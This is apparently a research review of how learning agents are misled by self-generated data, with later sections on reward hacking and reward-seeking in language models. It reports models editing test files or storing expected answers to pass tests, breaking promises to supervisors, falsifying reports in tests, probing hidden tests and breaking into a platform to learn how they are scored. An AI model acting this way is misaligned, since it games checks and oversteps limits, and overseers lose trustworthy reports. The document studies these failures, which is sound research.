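Rich and Gureckis point out that employers face the same problem, because a firm that screens out good applicants never sees how they would have worked out. Self-chosen data can also preserve a mistaken goal. The ice cream cart that seeks crowds in shorts might sell 50 cones beside such a crowd when people in coats at a winter fair would have bought 100. Selling 50 cones gives it no sign of a mistake. The fair was a distinguishing situation, but the cart learned nothing from it because it chose to park elsewhere. Brown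 and Young's maze agents, by contrast, kept their early goals because they lacked such situations.

### Actions with unrecorded reasons

An agent can try every option many times and still draw the wrong conclusion if its records leave out the reasons for its choices. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020), in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with an agent that walks into a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly, with equal probability. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. Always hugging therefore has an expected reward of 0.25.

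If the agent has hugged 95% of the teddies and 5% of the grizzlies, its hugs have earned 0.925 on average. A planning model that covers only actions and rewards, and leaves out the bear, will then assign a value of 0.925 to "go to the forest and hug". The agent will go to the forest instead of staying at home for 0.6, although even perfect play in the forest earns only 0.5. Schulte and Poupart's argument that an agent's own experience is unconfounded fails here because the part of the program that plans lacks information that the part that acted had. Rezende and colleagues note that a model of medical records could similarly learn that leaving hospital makes people healthy.

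If the agent chose between hugging and running by coin flip, its data would give the right figure. But an agent that acts at random may need an enormous amount of experience to reach the interesting parts of a complex environment. Rezende and colleagues propose recording a variable that lies between what the agent knows and what it does, then adjusting for that variable, just as one could adjust for weather in the shorts example if the data included it.

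In this example, the variable is the agent's inclination. The agent is inclined to hug 95% of teddies and 5% of grizzlies, and a random-number generator occasionally makes it do the opposite. Hugs that follow the inclination earn 0.925 on average, and hugs that go against it earn −0.425. Each inclination comes up half the time, so the adjusted average for hugging is 0.25. The occasional reversals are essential because, if the agent always followed its inclination, the records would contain no hugs that went against it, and recording the inclination wouldn't help.

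Bareinboim and colleagues ran several standard trial-and-error algorithms in the casino where machines pay out less when gamblers follow their inclinations. None did better than picking machines at random. The same remedy works here, because an algorithm that records the inclination before overriding it can learn that doing the opposite pays better.

Another problem arises when an agent takes two actions together. For example, a program that opens the vent whenever it waters the plants can't tell which action helped. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a sufficient condition for finding the direction of a causal arrow between two variables, which is that some intervention sets exactly one of them.

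Controlling too much can even prevent a learner from taking the best action. Bareinboim and colleagues show this with abstract variables, but the same problem can arise in a greenhouse. Suppose a program controls the heater but can't measure the temperature, and half the nights are cold. The heater's thermostat has a correct mode, which heats only on cold nights, and a reversed mode, which heats only on warm nights. The plants do well if the heater runs on cold nights and stays off on warm ones. A program that always sets the mode and also switches the heater on or off itself succeeds half the time, whatever settings it tries, and more nights of data don't help. A program that chooses the correct mode and leaves the heater alone succeeds every night. The first program fails because switching the heater directly overrides the thermostat, so the heater no longer responds to the temperature.

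### Language models that settle too early

Rich and Gureckis (2019), in *Lessons for artificial intelligence from the study of natural stupidity*, urged machine-learning researchers to study the biases of human learners. Recent tests of language-model agents support their advice.

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), models delegated 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two peers. One peer was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. In 30 runs each, GPT-5, GPT-4 and a small Qwen model tended to pick one peer within a few rounds, often the worse one, and stay with it to the end. Some wrong choices are understandable, because even after 25 questions to each, the better peer would have fewer correct answers about one time in five, but the models were wrong to stop checking the other peer. A standard algorithm called UCB, which gives less-tried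 options a bonus, mostly chose the better peer and still checked the other.

Telling the models to explore did not reliably fix the problem. In a larger test with several interacting agents, those prompted to balance exploration against exploitation often did worse than agents that picked peers at random. Performance improved substantially when an algorithm related to UCB chose the peers.

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) scored agents only on the best result they found, so a bad try did not lower their score. In one task, the agent had 36 or 48 queries to find the top of a hidden curve with many moderate hills and one tall, narrow peak. Models tended to find a moderate hill and spend their remaining queries around it. A rule a few lines long, which spread 80% of its queries across the whole range and used the rest near the best point so far, reached at least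 94% of the maximum. Across three tasks, GPT-5 scored between 62% and 93% of what simple rules of this kind did.

Splitting the same number of queries among several separate runs and keeping the best result improved the models' scores. The researchers prove that an ideal player couldn't gain from this on their tasks, but a player that tends to get stuck can, because separate runs don't share their early mistakes. If one run gets stuck 40% of the time, four independent runs all get stuck only 2.6% of the time. Periodically replacing the history with a summary also helped.

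Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily stop an agent from committing to an option too early. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models to choose among options with unknown rewards, using reinforcement learning for some and imitation for others. The trained agents performed about as well as the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, even on tasks six times longer than those in training. But they were more likely than the untrained models to abandon exploration early and fail badly. Agents trained to imitate UCB even outperformed it by exploring less. Average reward can be high despite these failures, because committing quickly earns more when the first impression is right, and those gains can outweigh the losses from runs where the agent stays with a worse option.

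A model's first impression may also come from text it has read. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), Austin, Suleman and Cheung gave the options descriptive labels. Informative labels made language models explore less, which helped performance when the labels matched the payoffs and severely hurt it when they didn't. What a model learned passively can thus determine which data it later collects.

### Tests that can only agree

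An agent may keep testing and still learn nothing if it picks tests that its current guess is bound to pass. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026), a model sees three examples, such as a bat, a seabird and a tarsier, and has up to 20 turns to find the hidden category. If the category is animals and the model guesses vertebrates, every vertebrate it proposes will get a yes. To find out that its guess is too narrow, it has to propose an animal that isn't a vertebrate, such as a beetle.

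The best of 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the category in 75% of games, and only 27% of its tests were confirming tests. Models without extended reasoning used confirming tests 66% to 82% of the time, and none of them found the category in more than 41% of games. A confirming test can refute a guess that is too broad. For example, if the guess is living things and the answer is animals, testing a plant would show that the guess is wrong. But Bertolazzi and colleagues built their games so that the first guess would usually be too narrow.

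In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency with rules about numbers. They tested two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. One asks for an example opposite to the last one in some respect, and the other asks the model to work out two complementary rules at once. Among six models that reasoned before answering, the prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%. Among five that answered directly, the first prompt raised it from 19% to 25%, but the second lowered it to 13%.

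Seeking confirmation explains only part of the failures. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B made 0.14 tests that contradicted its guess for every confirming test, down from 0.50 without reasoning, but its success rate rose from 33% to 41%.

### Experiments that cost too much

A sting costs a few cents, but some experiments destroy the robot or hurt someone. Let p be the probability that an avoided option is good after all, g the gain per use if it is, N the number of future uses, and c the cost of trying it if it is bad. If one try settles the question, the try is worthwhile when

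p × g × N > (1 − p) × c

With p = 0.1, g = 0.2 and N = 1,000, the expected gain is 20, so trying is worthwhile only if c is below about 22. That would justify risking a sting but not a crash. A learner can therefore be right to leave a belief untested even if it is false.

Random exploration picks actions without regard to the harm they might do. Suppose an agent acts at random on 1% of its steps, and one of its 20 possible actions does permanent damage. Over 10,000 steps, it has a 99% chance of doing that damage at least once. Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms avoid getting stuck on a false belief by retrying neglected options, which is safe only if a bad try does no lasting harm. Shah's tree-cutting agent learned from cutting down all its trees, but the lesson was useless where the trees couldn't grow back.

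An agent can make mistakes in a simulator with little harm, but if the designers fitted the simulator to the agent's own records, it will be least reliable about whatever the agent avoided. Other people's records can cover dangerous actions that nobody should repeat, though they may omit why people took those actions. When the beekeepers also got feedback on the options they passed up, most of them did not end up with the false belief. An investor can get this kind of feedback by checking the price of a share they decided not to buy, but a firm can't see how an applicant it turned away would have performed.

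Curiosity can lead an agent to experiment where it will learn the most. Zhao and colleagues reward an agent for intervening in states where it is unsure which variables affect which. The agent might learn, for example, that pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked. In one simulated chemistry task, direct tests of causal links raised accuracy in unfamiliar states from 48% to 63%, though results varied widely between runs. In another, they made almost no difference.

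The agent's reward is the entropy of its beliefs about causal links, which is close to zero for a link it is almost sure about. An agent that is confident in a false belief would therefore get little reward for testing it. The reward also doesn't penalize damage. In a fixed share of trials, the agent could choose at random among actions known to be reversible, which would test its confident beliefs as well as its uncertain ones. For other actions, it would still have to rely on a simulator, other people's records or an expert.

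## How acting can teach an agent to pursue the reward signal

An agent can also go wrong because it experiments well. If it tries enough actions and interprets the results correctly, it can learn what raises its reward. In most training, that is the judgement of a grader, such as a set of automatic tests, a reward model or a person. The designer wanted something else, which the grader was meant to measure.

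Take a language model that learns to write programs and earns a reward of 1 whenever its program passes the tests. The reward comes at the end of a chain of causes:

action → working program → passed tests → grader's judgement → reward

The model can also take a shortcut and make the tests pass without writing a working program. It might edit the test file, or write a program that stores the expected answers instead of computing them.

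| Program | Tests | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Pass | 1 |
| Works | Fail, because a test is faulty | 0 |
| Doesn't work | Pass, because the model stored the answers | 1 |
| Doesn't work | Fail | 0 |

A recording of honest programmers contains almost nothing but the first and last rows, so a learner that studied only this recording couldn't tell whether the reward depends on the program or on the tests. A model that tries things for itself may well hit on the third row, and can then compare it with the first:

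E[R | do(works, tests pass)] − E[R | do(doesn't work, tests pass)] = 1 − 1 = 0

If a model is rewarded when its program passes the tests, it gets the same reward whether or not the program works. The model has learned from its own interventions that passing the tests causes the reward, so it isn't causally confused. But if passing the tests becomes its goal, this knowledge only helps it pursue something nobody wanted.

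Unlike the CoinRun agent, which couldn't move the coin, the programming model can at any time create a situation where the proxy and the intended goal call for different actions, and it gets more reward there for pursuing the proxy.

### What a reward reinforces

Reinforcement learning typically adjusts a model in the direction

∇E[R] = E[R(τ) ∇ log π(τ)]

where τ is everything the model did in one attempt, including any reasoning it wrote down, and π(τ) is the probability of that attempt. Well-rewarded attempts become more likely, whatever the reason behind them. One model may write a correct program because the user needs it, and another may write the same program because it expects a grader to run tests. Both earn the same reward.

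Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking. A model can do either without the other, though people often confuse them. Reward hacking means taking actions that the designers didn't intend but that earn high reward, while reward-seeking means reasoning about what would earn high reward and acting on the answer.

| | Behaves as intended | Exploits the reward |
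|---|---|---|
| Doesn't reason about reward | Solves the programming task | A boat in a racing game circles for points instead of finishing |
| Reasons about reward | Leaves the tests alone because a grader would probably notice | Stores the answers because it expects a higher reward |

A model in the lower-left cell appears to behave well under supervision, but Meinke expects it to misbehave once it predicts that graders are absent or easy to fool.

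Reasoning about the grader can spread through training if it goes with success. Say that 10% of a model's attempts include such reasoning and succeed 80% of the time, while the rest succeed 60% of the time. If each round of training reweights attempts in proportion to their reward, the share of attempts with such reasoning changes by

Cov(s, R) / E[R] = 0.018 / 0.62 ≈ 0.03

where s is 1 for attempts that include the reasoning and 0 for others. The share rises to about 13% after one round and, at constant success rates, to about two-thirds after ten.

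This is a simple form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied the equation to reinforcement learning, including the training of small language models. In one experiment, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, and the researchers gave some actions a trait that correlated with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and receded when it was negative. So a habit can spread through training without contributing to the reward.

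### Learners that gain by changing their own data

A learner can also improve its score by changing the data it will receive next. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a news recommender that developers judge by how well it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by learning to predict its readers better or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

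Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the learner wouldn't learn to act on it even with unlimited training. They built small tests to find out when such incentives stay hidden. In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best prediction is zero for both. But whenever it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying in the next round.

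If both numbers have a variance of 1, honest predictions give an average total squared error of 2. Always predicting 0.6 for the first number raises its error to 1.36 but reduces the second number's error to zero, so the total falls to 1.36. Ordinary gradient descent didn't produce this strategy, because it adjusts each prediction to reduce only the current error, not errors in later rounds.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happened to predict above 0.5 made its own later rounds easier, so its copies came to dominate the population. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made this more likely. No learner needed a concept of reward, and the measure of performance did not change.

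In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The designers wanted it to consider only its immediate reward, in which case it should always defect.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Population-based training again often favoured the long-term strategy, which here is cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also favoured cooperation in three of five runs without a population. The agents in those three runs cooperated 80% to 90% of the time.

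This happened because the agent's previous move, which it couldn't observe, confounded its data. The agent usually repeated that move, so most of its records of defecting came after another defection and had a reward of −0.5, while most of its records of cooperating came after cooperation and had a reward of 0. Cooperating could therefore look at least as good as defecting, even though defecting always gives 0.5 more reward at the moment of choice.

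Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service in which showing readers an article increases their interest in its topic, and bored readers leave. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate than ordinary training did, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. These larger changes appeared only when accuracy was above about 60%. Among weak recommenders, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training.

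Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, brought the bad behaviour close to normal levels in the two small tests. It didn't work for the news service. These experiments show that such incentives can affect learners' behaviour, but not how common the incentives are in real systems, because the researchers built them in.

Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that the language model sometimes reasoned, unprompted, that a bad action during training might make similar actions more likely afterward. In their examples, it seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers shared. A model could use the same reasoning to protect a proxy goal.

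### Setting the grader against the developer

When the grader rewards what the developer wants, we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a model is following the grader's preferences or the developer's. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore intervened on the model's beliefs. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's beliefs about the grader's preferences change its behaviour.

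They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The styles were harmless alternatives, such as single or double quotation marks, and the documents never described how AI models behave, which left the copies nothing to imitate. With f for a style and R for how often a copy uses it, the measure is

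R(grader wants f, users don't) − R(users want f, grader doesn't)

A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preference when it conflicts with those of the other parties. The conflict is necessary because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties shared it.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right party in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four test settings.

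They then examined four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints favoured the grader more over users, leadership and an invented EU law. Behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so later checkpoints weren't simply more responsive to the documents. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

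In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. The table shows the percentage of times it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
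| Late | 87 | 9 |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 9% is more informative. The model mostly kept its promise once it believed that honesty earned reward, even though it also believed that leadership wanted the opposite. In a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the gap was again much larger for the late checkpoint.

All this evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The extra documents may also have changed the models in ways that nobody measured. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3 and found no effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning.

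A null result is hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their own documents and training recipe many times before the measurement worked reliably. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every such run produces a reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents its grader internally, and that suppressing this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

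### Why more varied training may not help

Varying the levels taught CoinRun agents to go for the coin, but this approach doesn't work when the proxy is the grader's judgement. If the grader is always right, its judgement never differs from the intended goal in training. If it is sometimes wrong, training rewards the agent for following the judgement wherever the two differ. A better grader can make a reward-seeker behave better in training without changing its motive.

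Varied training might even make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL* explores this with a mathematical model. Let p be the share of attempts in which the model reasons about reward, a its average reward in those attempts and b its average reward in the others. Its expected reward on a task is then

p × a + (1 − p) × b

Training raises p, a and b at different speeds, which depend partly on how varied the tasks are. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts, spread evenly over ten kinds of task. It can practice a trick that works on only one kind in 100 of those attempts. If there are 1,000 kinds of task, it can practice that trick only once. In both cases, it can practice working out what the grader checks in all 1,000 attempts.

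In simulations, training had to be more varied for reasoning about reward to take over when that reasoning was rarer at the start. This holds only if reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as narrower skills do. The model also assumes that learning to do a task directly doesn't help a reward-seeker on the same task, which the post describes as probably unrealistic.

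Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a more general framework that breaks the change in how common a trait is into the training pressures that caused it. The researchers checked this breakdown in several reinforcement-learning set-ups. The paper predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

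Like seeking reward, working out what the user wants and doing it is a strategy that carries over from task to task, and it earns just as much reward wherever the grader is accurate. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training rewards about equally, and calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise. Training on varied tasks favors general strategies over narrow tricks, but it doesn't determine which general strategy a model will learn.

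### When cheating on tests spreads

Højmark and colleagues investigated whether models that learn to exploit tests pick up more than a bad programming habit. They used two models that Redwood Research had trained to write code, with a reward for passing the tests and no check on the method. Both had learned to edit the test files. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

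None of the documents mentioned editing tests, so at least the first of these models had learned something broader than the exploit. The effect was much smaller in Kimi K2.5, so the same kind of training can have quite different results.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models rewarded for overt cheating during training also behaved worse on prompts unlike those in training. Højmark and colleagues suggest that such models come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

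Inoculation prompting reduced the damage. With this technique, developers tell the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, so using it no longer defies them. The reward and the cheating stay the same, so the damage seems to depend partly on how the model understands what it is doing. Højmark and colleagues note that some unwanted behaviour can remain.

A model that pursues reward may also experiment to find out how graders work. When METR, an independent evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. METR also found in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to learn how an evaluation scored them. Meinke takes the break-in as evidence of reward-seeking, since training had surely never rewarded that particular act.

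### The flawed reward and the agent's own data

None of these studies shows how much of the problem comes from self-generated data and how much from a flawed reward. To find out, researchers could borrow the tandem design of Ostrovski and colleagues. One model would practise with a flawed grader, and a second would train on the first model's attempts and rewards without acting itself. If both became equally sensitive to the grader, control over the data would not be the cause.

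A model can evidently pick up an unwanted goal like this one without acting, if it trains on recordings that show the goal being pursued. Højmark's grader-pleasing model learned by imitation. The researchers instructed a copy of the model to serve the grader, kept the attempts in which it did so, removed the instruction from the recorded reasoning, and trained the model on the result.

Self-generated data matter more for finding exploits that are absent from recorded data. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that exploration determines which behaviours and motives the reward evaluates. A grader that would reward editing the tests does no harm if the model never tries to edit them. If the model tries once in every 10,000 attempts, a million training attempts will include about 100 chances to reinforce the behaviour.

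With a different reward, the same process can improve an agent's alignment. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-20B on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness. The model improved on unfamiliar subjects and on general tests of alignment, as OpenAI had found with its own models. The effect was much weaker in the other models tested, perhaps because the training data were too poor or newer models had less room to improve.

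These gains suggest that practice doesn't have to corrupt a model's goals. But a reward-seeking model would also improve on the tests if it recognized them, so researchers would need to run a check like Højmark's, varying what the model believes about the grader.

### The case for systems that don't act

If acting for reward can produce such goals, one response is to build powerful systems that don't act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would make predictions and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. People could use it for research, including research on how to build superintelligent AI more safely. Bengio and his colleagues consider it particularly dangerous to give agents the job of researching how to build superintelligent AI.

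Two of their safeguards address the problem directly. The training objective would be fixed and independent of interactions with the real world, so the system couldn't raise its score by changing what happens. People could also restrict the system to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody read the answer. The system can't make its answer to such a question more accurate by influencing readers.

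In Krueger's first test, a learner that only made predictions still came to manipulate its own data. Training on fixed records, as Bengio and colleagues intend, would have prevented this. Krueger and colleagues agree that offline training can hide the incentive to manipulate data, but they call the approach potentially brittle because a seemingly harmless change to the procedure can reveal the incentive again. For example, if a company deployed 20 predictors and kept the one with the best track record, it would add a selection step much like population-based training, even if each predictor had learned only from fixed data.

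Someone also has to act on the predictions. Krueger and colleagues mention a medical model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because doctors had treated them more aggressively. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of these patients die with intensive care and 15% would die with ordinary care, while 10% of other pneumonia patients die. The model correctly predicts the 5%. If a hospital moved its asthma patients to ordinary care because of this prediction, their death rate would triple.

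If a program makes the decision instead of a hospital, the predictor becomes part of an agent. The agent faces the drift into unfamiliar situations that Kirk and Krueger described, and it may treat its own choices as evidence about hidden facts. To avoid the hospital's mistake, it would have to estimate the death rate under do(ordinary care), which it can do only if its records include the doctors' reasons or the results of someone else's experiment.
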